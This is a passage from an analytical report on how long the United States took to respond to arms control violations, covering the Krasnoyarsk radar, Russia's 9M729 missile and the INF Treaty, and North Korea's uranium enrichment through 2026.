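On July 19, 1988, less than two weeks after the White House meeting, a Soviet official offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* suggested that news of the meeting had prompted the offer. The news may have affected the timing, but the six Soviet officials had written down nearly the same terms eight months earlier as a last resort.

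Washington would not accept the condition. It was paying for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research program on missile defenses, which the ABM Treaty restricted and Moscow wanted to stop. Soviet officials then tried to save the buildings. In September Gorbachev proposed making the station an international center for space research, and in October the government transferred it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

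The Americans insisted on demolition because Nitze and Timbie wanted to restore the years of warning that the treaty depended on. If the shells of the buildings had been left standing, the Soviet Union could have refitted them much faster than it could have started again. The Americans required the Soviet Union to destroy both antennas and the buildings that held them, but the power supply and other support structures could stay.

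Gorbachev dropped all conditions in a letter to President Bush in September 1989. Shevardnadze announced the decision that month at a meeting with Secretary of State James Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, and on October 23 told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth about the station, and implied that the military had misled it. His account is hard to reconcile with the documents. Katayev had described the violation to colleagues in the party apparatus in 1986, and Shevardnadze's name is on the 1987 paper that discussed dismantling as a bargaining chip.

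American officials saw the first evidence of dismantling in May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*. Public argument about the site continued in the Soviet Union, where a Moscow newspaper was still printing readers' letters about it in January 1991, according to FBIS's *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991), a US government translation from the Soviet press.

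### How long the response took

| Possible end point | Date | Time since detection in July 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Construction stops | October 1987 | 4 years 3 months |
| Conditional offer to dismantle | July 1988 | 5 years |
| Unconditional promise | September 1989 | 6 years 2 months |
| Public admission | October 1989 | 6 years 3 months |
| First signs of dismantling | May 1990 | 6 years 10 months |

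On a strict reading, only dismantling the radar counts as an effective response, so the response lag was at least 6 years and 10 months. The round figure of six years measures the time to the Soviet promise or admission, neither of which changed the radar itself.

The earliest date can be defended because the halt kept the radar from coming any closer to operation. By July 1988 the CIA was reporting that no serious work was being done at the site and that weather damage had not been repaired. But the Soviet Union could have lifted its moratorium at any time, and Reagan's negotiators told the Soviets that even a complete freeze would not correct the violation.

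Most of the delay came after the formal finding. The administration reached its hedged conclusion in six months and its firm one in 19 months. More than five years then passed before the Soviet Union began dismantling the radar.

### Why Moscow gave way

The United States refused to conclude the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), then under negotiation, while the radar stood. It kept up this pressure without a new weapons program or a decision on material breach. In *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1988) told Congress that the radar made such an agreement impossible. The refusal seems to have mattered in Moscow. Krepon writes that Gorbachev wanted and needed a treaty reducing strategic forces, and Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that dismantling the radar would open the way to one. The refusal did not extend to the INF Treaty, which Reagan signed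 in December 1987, while the radar was still standing and less than two months after construction stopped.

The most plausible explanation for the timing is that Washington was withholding something and that by 1989 Gorbachev wanted it enough to make concessions. The American demand had changed little since early 1985, when a State Department official warned that talks on defense and space would be difficult without a solution at Krasnoyarsk. Soviet policy, however, had changed. Podvig (2013), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, used Katayev's papers to show that the Soviet leadership was eager for arms reductions and regarded SDI as an obstacle to them. At Jackson Hole the Soviet Union also stopped insisting that START wait for limits on SDI and offered a more flexible position on sea-launched cruise missiles (Los Angeles Times, *Bush, Gorbachev to Meet Next Year*). The radar was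 one of several concessions by a government that had decided to improve relations. Without that decision, the American refusal might have continued for many more years without result.

The threat to declare a material breach probably contributed less. Reagan never carried it out, and the unconditional promise came eight months after he left office.

The radar's small military value helps explain why Washington was willing to wait more than it explains why Moscow eventually gave the radar up. It did make the radar easier to give up, but the radar had just as little military value in 1984, when Moscow would not discuss stopping work.

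### What the radar was worth

The senators who wrote to Reagan believed that the radar would manage a missile defense. It stood near Soviet missile fields, and they calculated that it would have about ten times the power of each radar in an American defense system planned in 1969. By building inland, the Soviet Union had also given up at least six minutes of warning, which seemed strange for a radar meant only to warn. The senators' inference was reasonable without knowing how much it would have cost to build in the far north.

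The technical evidence suggested that the radar was poorly suited to missile defense. According to Podvig's 2002 article, radars of this family used wavelengths of 1.5 to 2 meters, while the radar that guided Moscow's permitted missile defense used a wavelength of about a centimeter. For an antenna of a given size, longer waves locate a target less precisely. Krepon notes that an enemy could quickly destroy any such installation in a war. Herres told the July 1988 meeting that the Soviet Union could break out of the treaty without this radar, and that the radar alone added little to its ability to do so. In testimony held by the CIA, an official told senators that US intelligence agencies, which disagreed about whether the radar could manage a battle at all, had never judged a nationwide Soviet defense "likely" in the near term.

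The Krasnoyarsk radar would have added little even for early warning. It was meant to close a gap in coverage, but Podvig found that the only American missiles able to use that gap were on Trident submarines in the Pacific, and those missiles were not suited to a disarming first strike.

The more serious worry was that large radars take longer to build than any other part of a missile defense, so each one the Soviet Union finished early would give the United States less warning of a nationwide system. The Joint Chiefs accepted that Krasnoyarsk had reduced this warning time, but did not think the reduction was large.

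The long delay did the United States little harm because the radar never operated. The Soviet Union spent, in Shevardnadze's words, "millions and millions of rubles" on the station and then had to pay for its demolition. That left it worse off than if it had never built the radar, whereas Iklé had feared that a detected cheater could count on breaking even.

The US government had not expected to have so much time, however. In 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported that the radar would become operational in 1987, and the secret report that Gertz obtained gave the date as 1988. In July 1988 the CIA thought the radar was still three or four years away from operation. Soviet radar construction often ran late, and Podvig records that two other radars of the same family went into service five years behind schedule. If the Krasnoyarsk radar had been finished in 1987, it could have been working for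 about two years before Gorbachev promised to take it down.

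## Russia's 9M729 missile and the INF Treaty, 2008 to 2019

Unlike the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the Soviet Union gave up before it was operational, Russia's 9M729 cruise missile reached army units while American officials were still trying to persuade Russia to give it up. The missile broke the INF Treaty, and the United States left the treaty over it in August 2019. Russia has since fired the missile at Ukraine.

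### How two kinds of test hid one missile

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometers. It did not cover missiles carried by ships or aircraft, which either party could test from a fixed launcher on land. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a statement Coats gave reporters in November 2018, Russia exploited this exception. It first fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometers, as if testing a missile for ships. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometers, as if testing a permitted short-range weapon. Together, these tests let Russia develop a missile that could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher.

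Each kind of test could be lawful on its own. The treaty allowed the long flights if Russia planned to put the missile on ships or aircraft, which satellite images could not establish, and it allowed the short flights if the missile could go no farther. The United States therefore had to show that both series involved the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) said this would presumably require advanced methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test. The missile's designer, the Novator bureau, was also developing similar cruise missiles, including one for the short-range Iskander system. Coats thought Russia had counted on permitted missiles, tested from the same site, to hide the violation.

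Independent analysts had trouble even identifying the weapon. The United States announced the violation in July 2014 without naming the missile. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* (2014) suggested that it was the R-500, an Iskander missile with published range estimates of 500 to 2,000 kilometers. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, ruled out the Iskander that December.

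### When American analysts first suspected a breach

The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the United States identified suspicious Russian activity as early as 2008. In the New York Times article *US Says Russia Violated Arms Treaty*, Gordon (2014) reports that, according to American officials, the missile tests began as early as 2008 and the administration concluded by the end of 2011 that they were a compliance concern.

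Senate testimony gives a date between these. Schneider and Jacobson (2014), in *Admin. Official*, report that Brian McKeon, a White House official, told senators that intelligence agencies had flagged "an issue" in mid-September 2010, when the Senate was considering New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. McKeon said that two committees learned of the issue a day before one of them voted on the treaty, and that the Director of National Intelligence raised it with all senators later that month. Two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, replied that the Senate had not received everything it needed. McKeon had worked on New START for the vice president, so he had an interest in showing that the administration had told the Senate promptly. But his date also meant that the administration had waited more than two and a half years before complaining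 to Moscow, so he is unlikely to have chosen it to look good.

These dates can all be right. American sensors may have recorded a test in 2008 that analysts connected with the treaty in 2010 and judged a probable violation by the end of 2011. In that case, the 2008 test would be the first sign of a violation, and the end of 2011 would be the best available date for detection. A "compliance concern" could mean something weaker than a probable violation, but The Daily Beast reported that John Kerry, who became secretary of state in 2013, already knew in 2012 that Russia was violating the treaty.

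| Starting point | Date | Time to the formal finding (July 2014) | Time to the US withdrawal (August 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight tests begin | 2008 | About 6 years | About 11 years |
| Intelligence agencies flag an issue | September 2010 | 3 years 10 months | 8 years 11 months |
| The administration sees a compliance concern | End of 2011 | 2 years 7 months | 7 years 7 months |
| First complaint to Moscow | May 2013 | 1 year 2 months | 6 years 3 months |

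### From suspicion to accusation

Gottemoeller first raised the matter with Russian officials in May 2013. Russia answered that it had investigated and considered the case closed, according to the Arms Control Association. In January 2014 American officials told NATO allies about the tests, but the State Department said it was still reviewing whether they violated the treaty. *U.S. Says Russia Tested Cruise Missile, Violating Treaty* (The New York Times, 2014) reported that the president's most senior advisers unanimously agreed in early July that the tests were a violation. President Obama informed President Putin by letter on July 28, and the State Department published the finding that week. An official told the Arms Control Association that the intelligence agencies had "high confidence" in it.

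The formal finding came 31 months after detection, compared with 19 months for the Reagan administration's firm finding on the Krasnoyarsk radar, which satellites could see. The Federation of American Scientists' analysis offered two technical reasons for the slower finding on the missile. The intelligence agencies may have disagreed for years about its range, or the early flights may have stayed under 500 kilometers. According to Coats's later statement, the long flights came first, which makes the second reason less likely. But his statement suggests a similar reason, that analysts had only half of the evidence until Russia fired the missile from a mobile launcher. Coats did not give the date of that test.

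Technical doubt is a weaker explanation for the 17 months between the end of 2011 and the first complaint, because a government can ask a question without being certain of the answer. Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state for arms control under President George W. Bush, suspected that the violation was inconvenient for an administration that wanted further agreements with Russia. He admitted that this was "only a sense", but the violation did put future treaties at risk. According to The Daily Beast, Kerry told a closed hearing that the Senate would not pass another treaty if senators knew that somebody was cheating. According to The Diplomat, the need to protect intelligence sources and methods was probably why Obama's officials never explained the violation in public.

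### Russia's denials and countercharges

For several years Russia denied that the missile existed. American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved, but did not publish the missile's name. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* records that Christopher Ford, a National Security Council official, publicly named it on November 29, 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile and argued about its range instead. This quick change suggests that American secrecy had made the denial easier to maintain.

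Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications" in November 2018. He described the 9M729 as an upgraded Iskander missile and said that when Russia fired it to its maximum range in September 2017, it flew less than 480 kilometers. Russian officials said the missile was longer than its predecessor because it carried a larger warhead and guidance system. Coats said Russia had received detailed information about the flights from the fixed launcher but would not answer questions about them. Russian officials instead demanded more information, which Coats interpreted as an effort to learn how the United States had detected the violation.

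Russia also accused the United States of three violations: using target missiles with characteristics similar to banned ones in tests of its defenses, having armed drones that Russia considered equivalent to cruise missiles, and having missile defense launchers in Europe that could fire cruise missiles (Arms Control Association, *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2019) dates the accusation about the launchers to July 28, 2014, the day of Obama's letter.

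Russia's accusation concerned the Mk-41 launchers at a missile defense site in Romania. It had some technical basis, although the timing makes it look like a reply to Obama's letter. After leaving the treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41. The Pentagon said the test system differed from the one in Romania, but Russia had no right to inspect the Romanian site. Even if the launchers did break the treaty, that would not have made the 9M729 legal.

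### Obama's choice to stay in the treaty

Eleven days before Obama's letter, a House subcommittee held a hearing named after Iklé's article, "After Detection—What?". In the transcript, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (House Armed Services Committee, 2015), three witnesses largely agreed that the United States should not leave the treaty yet.

Rademaker thought Moscow would welcome an American withdrawal. Russian officials had complained to him that the treaty was unfair because China, North Korea and Iran could have missiles that Russia could not. He wanted Russia to take the blame for ending the treaty. Steven Pifer of the Brookings Institution, a former ambassador, added that withdrawal would free Russia to deploy missiles for which the United States had no counterpart. Developing an American equivalent would take time and draw money from other programs. The missiles would also need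 bases near Russia, which Pifer did not expect allies in Europe or Asia to offer. Pifer wanted those allies to press Moscow themselves, and pointed out that Reagan had stayed in the ABM Treaty after the United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Jim Thomas of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research group, focused more on speed. He urged the Pentagon to start designing missiles and discussing bases with allies immediately, so that deployment could follow quickly if a president decided to leave the treaty. He suggested that the army might even keep a small experimental force on barges, where the treaty allowed it, and bring it ashore later. Thomas thought this preparation would also give American negotiators more leverage.

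The administration stayed in the treaty and kept talking to Russia. It reviewed economic and military options that might push Russia back into compliance or counter the missile. It did not call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes, until October 2016, more than two years after the finding. The commission met in November and made no progress.

Meanwhile, Russia was preparing the missile for use. Through most of 2016, American officials doubted that it had deployed any, but in October some of them told The New York Times that Russia was making more missiles than testing required. According to the Congressional Research Service, Russia evidently deployed the missile in December 2016, when it kept one unit at the Kapustin Yar test site and moved another to a different base. General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, publicly confirmed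 the deployment in March 2017.

Nitze had told the Senate that the United States would notice a hidden missile force in time to respond. The United States did detect the 9M729 about five years before Russia deployed it, but did not start research on a comparable missile until a year after the deployment. The case for patience was that the missile changed little. James Mattis, President Trump's first defense secretary, said in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage". Reagan's officials had judged the Krasnoyarsk radar similarly, but the radar was an unfinished building, while the 9M729 was in service and could carry nuclear warheads.

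### Trump's decision to leave

The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing the treaty. On December 8 it announced a strategy that combined further talks with economic measures against companies that had worked on the missile. The Pentagon would also begin research on a conventionally armed ground-launched missile, a step the treaty allowed. The administration offered to stop the research and lift the economic measures if Russia complied. The Special Verification Commission met again that month without resolving anything.

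On October 20, 2018, Trump announced at a campaign rally that the United States would leave the treaty, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. The announcement seemed to surprise NATO allies. Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018) reports that a group of them led by Germany asked for one last attempt at diplomacy. On December 4, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach, a step Reagan never took over Krasnoyarsk, and gave it 60 days to comply. Congress had already required Trump to say by January 15 whether Russia was in material breach. The NATO allies jointly stated for the first time that Russia had violated the treaty, more than four years after the American finding.

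In Geneva on January 15, 2019, Russian diplomats offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach a banned range. In exchange, the United States would demonstrate that the launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire cruise missiles. American officials refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles, launchers and supporting infrastructure. Their technical objection was reasonable, because displaying a missile reveals little about its range and a short demonstration flight does not rule out a longer one. A Russian official had said in December that Russia was ready to discuss mutual inspections. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) concludes that neither government made a serious effort to save the treaty after Trump's announcement.

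On February 2, 2019, the United States suspended its obligations and gave the six months' notice that the treaty required. The White House (2019) counted nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings with Russia. Russia suspended its own participation the same day, and the American withdrawal took effect on August 2, nine and a half months after Trump's announcement. The notice period accounted for six of those months, and most of the overall delay had come before the announcement.

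### Was leaving an effective response?

The US withdrawal ended Russia's violation only by ending its treaty obligation, and Russia kept the missiles. The White House had said that only the complete and verifiable destruction of the missiles could save the treaty, so US pressure failed by the White House's own standard.

Withdrawal let the United States build missiles of its own, which might have canceled Russia's advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* reports that supporters of the decision thought it no longer made sense for the United States to obey a treaty that Russia was breaking. The Pentagon had requested nearly $100 million in the 2020 budget year to develop three new missile systems. On August 18, 2019, 16 days after the withdrawal, it fired a ground-launched cruise missile more than 500 kilometers from an island off California. The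 Pentagon could test the missile so soon because it was a version of the navy's Tomahawk, which had been in service for decades.

Fielding a comparable American weapon took longer. The US Army received its first battery of Typhon launchers, which fire Tomahawk missiles from the ground, in late 2022, 11 years after detection and six years after the Russian deployment. It sent launchers to the Philippines in April 2024.

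The new American missiles also did little to counter the 9M729, which had caused the dispute. Coats thought Russia had designed it to threaten military and economic targets in Europe. But the day after the withdrawal, Mark Esper, Mattis's successor, said he wanted to put American missiles in Asia, where China was the main concern. NATO had announced in June that it would not "mirror what Russia does" and had no intention of putting new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe. It promised to consider other measures, such as air and missile defenses. The Federation of American Scientists had argued in a 2014 analysis that existing American and NATO forces could offset the missile anyway. If so, Russia gained little advantage from it, but because of those forces rather than the withdrawal.

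The case is best treated as unresolved. Its response lag exceeds seven years and seven months, the time from detection to the end of the treaty. If the withdrawal counted as an effective response, the lag would equal that figure, but then an injured party could always end a violation by abolishing the rule.

### The missile after the treaty

After the American withdrawal, Russia declared a moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Western governments replied that Russia had already deployed the 9M729. On August 4, 2025, Russia announced that it would no longer limit where it put such missiles, and Ukrainian officials say Russia began firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, a former party to the INF Treaty, on August 21. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites an official who counted 23 launches between August 21 and late October, and two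 more in 2022. The War Zone's *Russia's Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* (2025) cautions that the 2022 launches may not have been attacks.

The attacks continued in 2026. A Ukrainian law enforcement source told Reuters that Russia fired at least four of the missiles on February 17 (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at Middlebury College, and analysts at Janes, a defense intelligence company, examined photographs of debris and concluded that the debris probably came from the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. *Ukraine* (Bossi, 2026) describes apparent wreckage of another 9M729 after heavy strikes on Kyiv in late May.

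The attacks have also produced evidence about the missile's range. Ukraine's prosecutors say a 9M729 that hit a house in the village of Lapaiivka on October 5, 2025, had flown more than 1,200 kilometers, at least two and a half times the maximum Ryabkov gave in 2018. Russia could have improved the missile in the meantime, so the flight doesn't prove what the version tested before 2015 could do. But the flight, which came six years after the treaty ended, is consistent with what two American administrations had concluded from secret evidence.

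## North Korea's uranium enrichment since 2002

The United States responded much faster to North Korea's uranium enrichment effort than to Russia's 9M729 missile, which it detected 17 months before complaining to Moscow. American intelligence agencies concluded in mid-2002 that North Korea was secretly trying to enrich uranium. An American envoy confronted the North Korean government in early October, and in November the United States and its partners suspended fuel oil deliveries to the country. In 2026, North Korea is still enriching uranium and adding to its plants.

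### How centrifuges work, and why they are hard to find

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 4 or 5 percent, and a bomb needs about 93 percent. To raise the share, engineers turn uranium into a gas and spin it in a centrifuge, a fast-rotating cylinder. The slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, which leaves a little more uranium-235 near the center. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so a plant pipes the gas through a long series of them, called a cascade. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators add centrifuges or feed the product through again.

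The simplest type of uranium bomb takes about 60 kilograms of enriched uranium, which 1,300 good centrifuges could produce in about three years. A more advanced design needs somewhat less than half as much. These figures come from the physicist Richard Garwin, cited in Pollack (2003), *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework*.

Uranium enrichment is easier to hide than plutonium production. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside a reactor, and about 6 kilograms is enough for a weapon. Satellites can see the heat a reactor gives off, and extracting the plutonium from its fuel takes a large, heavily shielded chemical plant. Enrichment centrifuges use modest amounts of electricity and fit into an ordinary industrial building. The earliest evidence of an enrichment program therefore tends to be a record of purchases, which can show what a country wants to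 build but not where it is building it or how far it has got.

### What the 1994 agreement covered

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. By 1993 it was in dispute with the IAEA over plutonium, and that year the agency's Board first referred it to the Security Council. In October 1994 North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework, which settled the dispute for a time. North Korea froze a small reactor and a plutonium extraction plant at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. In return, an American-led consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to build two reactors less suited to producing plutonium for bombs. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year.

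The freeze halted construction of two reactors that, according to Pollack, could have yielded about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than 40 weapons.

The Framework dealt with enrichment only indirectly, through North Korea's promise to work toward the goals of a 1992 declaration in which both Koreas had renounced enrichment plants. The NPT allows members to enrich uranium, but only if they declare their plants and accept IAEA safeguards. Pollack points out that North Korea had no working plant to declare in 2002, and that it did not have to open undeclared sites until KEDO had built a significant part of the first reactor. A secret program to make bomb material clearly broke the purpose of these agreements, but there was more room to dispute which clause it broke and when.

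### From the first signs to the oil suspension

The first signs of an enrichment program date from the late 1990s. NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program* cites the journalist Seymour Hersh's account of a June 2002 CIA report that dated Pakistani help to 1997. Pakistan denied any role. According to a 1999 US Energy Department document, North Korea was in the early stages of acquiring an enrichment capability. A South Korean defense official later said that his country's military learned in 1999 of a North Korean attempt to import enrichment equipment and told the United States. At the time, American officials were more worried about a suspected plutonium facility hidden underground at Kumchang-ni. Inspectors went there in May 1999 and found nothing nuclear.

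The evidence became much stronger after 2001, when the CIA says North Korea began seeking centrifuge materials in large quantities. The agencies reached their judgment in early summer 2002. Secretary of State Colin Powell knew of the judgment before he met the North Korean foreign minister on July 31, but did not raise it. He later explained that "we wanted to move forward with the North Koreans."

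Japanese diplomacy, rather than new intelligence, may have changed the administration's mind. In late August Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi told American officials that he would soon visit North Korea. Pollack thought Washington feared that other governments' agendas would come to determine its options in Korea, according to the journalist Selig Harrison, who quotes him in *Did North Korea Cheat?*. The administration sped up plans to send James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, who confronted the North Koreans less than three weeks after Koizumi's visit.

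According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Kelly's evidence included purchases of material for centrifuges. Kelly said the North Koreans admitted to the program. By NRDC's account, they "did not deny" it at first but denied it afterwards. On October 16, a White House spokesman declared North Korea in "material breach" of the Agreed Framework. The same day, Hayes (2002) cautioned in *The Agreed Framework is Dead* that it was "not yet clear exactly what the North Koreans have done", since low-enriched uranium can serve as reactor fuel.

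In November KEDO decided to suspend the oil shipments from December. The Congressional Research Service (2002) called this the Bush administration's first substantive response. It was very quick for arms control. The administration made its formal finding about four months after detection, far sooner than in the Krasnoyarsk and 9M729 cases, and adopted a countermeasure a month later.

### What North Korea did next

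North Korea had been receiving the oil in exchange for keeping its plutonium program frozen. In December 2002 it expelled the IAEA's inspectors and moved to restart the Yongbyon reactor, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. The Congressional Research Service (2003) warned that North Korea might openly produce nuclear weapons within six months. The spent fuel that had been under IAEA seal for eight years contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and the restarted reactor could add roughly one bomb's worth a year. The IAEA Board referred North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003.

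The United States had no further measure ready that was likely to stop any of this. It was preparing to invade Iraq, and Pollack called its policy toward North Korea at the end of 2002 "reactive if not passive". The United States, China and North Korea met in April 2003, and South Korea, Japan and Russia then joined them in the six-party talks.

North Korea tested a plutonium device in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. The talks continued, and a year later North Korea agreed to disable three facilities at Yongbyon and to declare all its nuclear programs by December 31, 2007. By then diplomats had spent more than four years recovering part of what the 1994 freeze had provided, and they had made little progress on uranium. The Congressional Research Service (2007) noted that American intelligence officials did not know where the uranium program was based. The talks broke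 down, and in 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors who had returned to monitor the shutdown, and they have not been back since.

Outsiders first saw the centrifuges because North Korea chose to show them. On November 12, 2010, North Korean officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, and two Stanford colleagues to a new building at Yongbyon's fuel fabrication site, one of three facilities North Korea had promised in 2007 to disable. *What I Found in North Korea* (Hecker 2010), published that December, describes an ultramodern control room and two halls holding what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker wrote that the program's existence did not surprise him, but its size and sophistication did.

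At the rate Garwin had assumed, 2,000 machines could make about 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for about one bomb of the more advanced type. The hosts said the plant made reactor fuel. In *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, Albright and Brannan (2011) thought that North Korea had achieved more than Iran in less time if its statements were accurate, apparently by copying a more advanced centrifuge. A plant like this is hard to build without years of work elsewhere. DeTrani (2013) told the Senate that the United States assessed that this plant and others North Korea had not disclosed were making uranium for weapons.

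### The quarrel over the 2002 intelligence

The most consequential American claim was a CIA estimate, given to Congress in November 2002, that North Korea was building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. Fox News' *U.S. Fears Nuclear Weapons Production Line in North Korea* reported that such a plant would probably need more than 1,000 centrifuges, and that it was unclear whether American intelligence knew where the plant was.

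Harrison argued that the administration had exaggerated the evidence. Pollack had already complained of "the imprecision in the CIA analysis" and suggested that North Korea might have wanted enrichment partly to fuel the reactors KEDO was building, since the consortium had promised only the first load of fuel. Kelly had called the program "several years old", while other officials had told Congress and allies that it seemed to be in its "early stages". Both descriptions could be true if North Korea had bought parts for years but assembled few of them.

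Official confidence fell in 2007. On February 27 Senator Jack Reed asked Joseph DeTrani, the intelligence official responsible for North Korea, whether the original evidence had shown a program or merely aspirations. DeTrani answered that in 2002 the agencies had had high confidence that North Korea was acquiring what it needed for a production-scale program. He put their confidence that the program still existed at "the mid-confidence level". One Free Korea's *Joe DiTrani on the Not-Quite-Agreed Framework and N. Korea's Uranium Program* (2007) reproduces the exchange. According to *U.S. admits doubts on Korea arms*, the agencies defined that level to mean that analysts disagreed about the information or had not fully corroborated it.

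Many commentators took this as a retreat from the 2002 judgment, but SpaceWar's *Spy Agency Defends Intelligence On North Korea Nuclear Program* reports DeTrani's clarification that the agencies stood by that judgment and were less certain only about the present. Christopher Hill, the chief American negotiator, nevertheless made much the same point as the skeptics in the Arms Control Association story, saying that North Korea had bought a number of parts and that Washington did not know "how far they got". Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) pointed out that reporters had raised doubts about the CIA's estimate as early as 2003.

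Hecker's visit showed that North Korea did have a large enrichment program, so the agencies were right to suspect that the purchases would lead to a plant. It could not show whether a plant was under construction in 2002 or working by 2005, because nobody outside North Korea knew what other sites the country had. The agencies' judgment about North Korea's intentions has held up much better than their forecast of when it would produce weapons, but the forecast mattered more in deciding how quickly to act.

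### Whether the quick response made matters worse

The CIA estimated that the enrichment plant was at least two or three years from full operation. The plutonium at Yongbyon could become bombs within months. Suspending the oil put pressure on the enrichment program but removed North Korea's main reason to keep the plutonium program frozen. Reed called the suspension "a very costly decision" that had led to a fourfold increase in North Korea's nuclear weapons. KPBS's *Questions Arise over 2002 CIA Report on N. Korea* (2007) traced the same sequence from the CIA report through the end of the oil supplies to the nuclear test.

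An article published by the Arms Control Association argues that this was part of a longer pattern of tit-for-tat, in which North Korea cooperated when Washington cooperated and retaliated when Washington went back on its promises. The United States had indeed fallen behind on its commitments. KEDO was due to finish the first reactor in 2003 but was still pouring concrete for it in August 2002.

Defenders of the response can answer that North Korea would have built its weapons anyway. It started looking for centrifuges in the 1990s, while it was receiving the oil and the Clinton administration was seeking better relations, so American hostility after 2001 cannot explain the program's origin. Continuing the deliveries would also have rewarded cheating. Some critics had wanted to abandon the Framework even without the enrichment. *The Denuclearization of North Korea* (2002) called the Framework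 unacceptable, partly because the promised reactors would themselves produce material usable in weapons. North Korea had also been threatening since February 2001 to leave the agreement over delays in building the reactors.

This answer is persuasive about uranium but weaker about plutonium. North Korea kept enriching uranium through both confrontation and negotiation, and another few years of oil probably would not have stopped it. But the plutonium freeze had held for eight years, and Powell acknowledged in 2002 that North Korea was keeping its commitments under the Framework. Even if the freeze was going to fail eventually, the United States gave up whatever time remained and got no limit on enrichment in exchange. The response window for the uranium was long enough for the United States to press North Korea on enrichment before the plant was ready, while inspectors continued to monitor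 the plutonium, though nobody can know whether that would have worked.

### The enrichment sites in 2025 and 2026

The IAEA now uses satellite images and published material to track enrichment at Yongbyon and at Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports a third suspected site at Kusong.

North Korea began constructing another building at Yongbyon in December 2024. By June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had told the Board that it resembled the Kangson plant, according to UN News (2025). North Korea itself again provided confirmation. On June 3, 2026, state media published photographs of its leader, Kim Jong Un, walking between rows of centrifuges at a new plant. *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* (Davenport, 2026) reports Kim's claim that the country's capacity to make weapons-grade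 material had more than doubled in five years. An American diplomat told the IAEA Board that month that the reports were "deeply troubling" and that the United States remained committed to North Korea's complete denuclearization.

The IAEA compared the photographs with satellite images taken during construction and identified the building as Yongbyon's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades. In its August 2026 report, the IAEA also said it had found signs that an annex at Kangson began operating in January (The Korea Times, *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*, 2026). In November, Grossi told the Board that North Korea had built another extension to the original Yongbyon plant between mid-September and late October (AsiaOne, *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon*, 2026).

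VERTIC, a British research group on verification, estimates that the known plants at Yongbyon and Kangson can together make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026). By Garwin's figures, that is enough for at least 12 of the more advanced bombs, roughly 12 times what the hall Hecker saw could have supplied. The Federation of American Scientists put North Korea's arsenal at about 60 warheads in March 2026. Outside observers noticed the new Yongbyon building within months of construction starting, but this did not stop North Korea from finishing it.

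### The minimum response lag

No response has ended the enrichment or removed the advantage it gave, so the case is unresolved. In early December 2026 President Trump was hinting at a meeting with Kim, according to The Korea Herald's *Trump again hints at possibility of meeting N. Korean leader* (2026). Feng (2026), in *On North Korea's nukes, Donald Trump has set himself up for failure*, expects that the United States would have to accept North Korea's bombs to get a meeting. China's leader, Xi Jinping, who had just received Kim in Beijing, did not publicly press him about the bombs.

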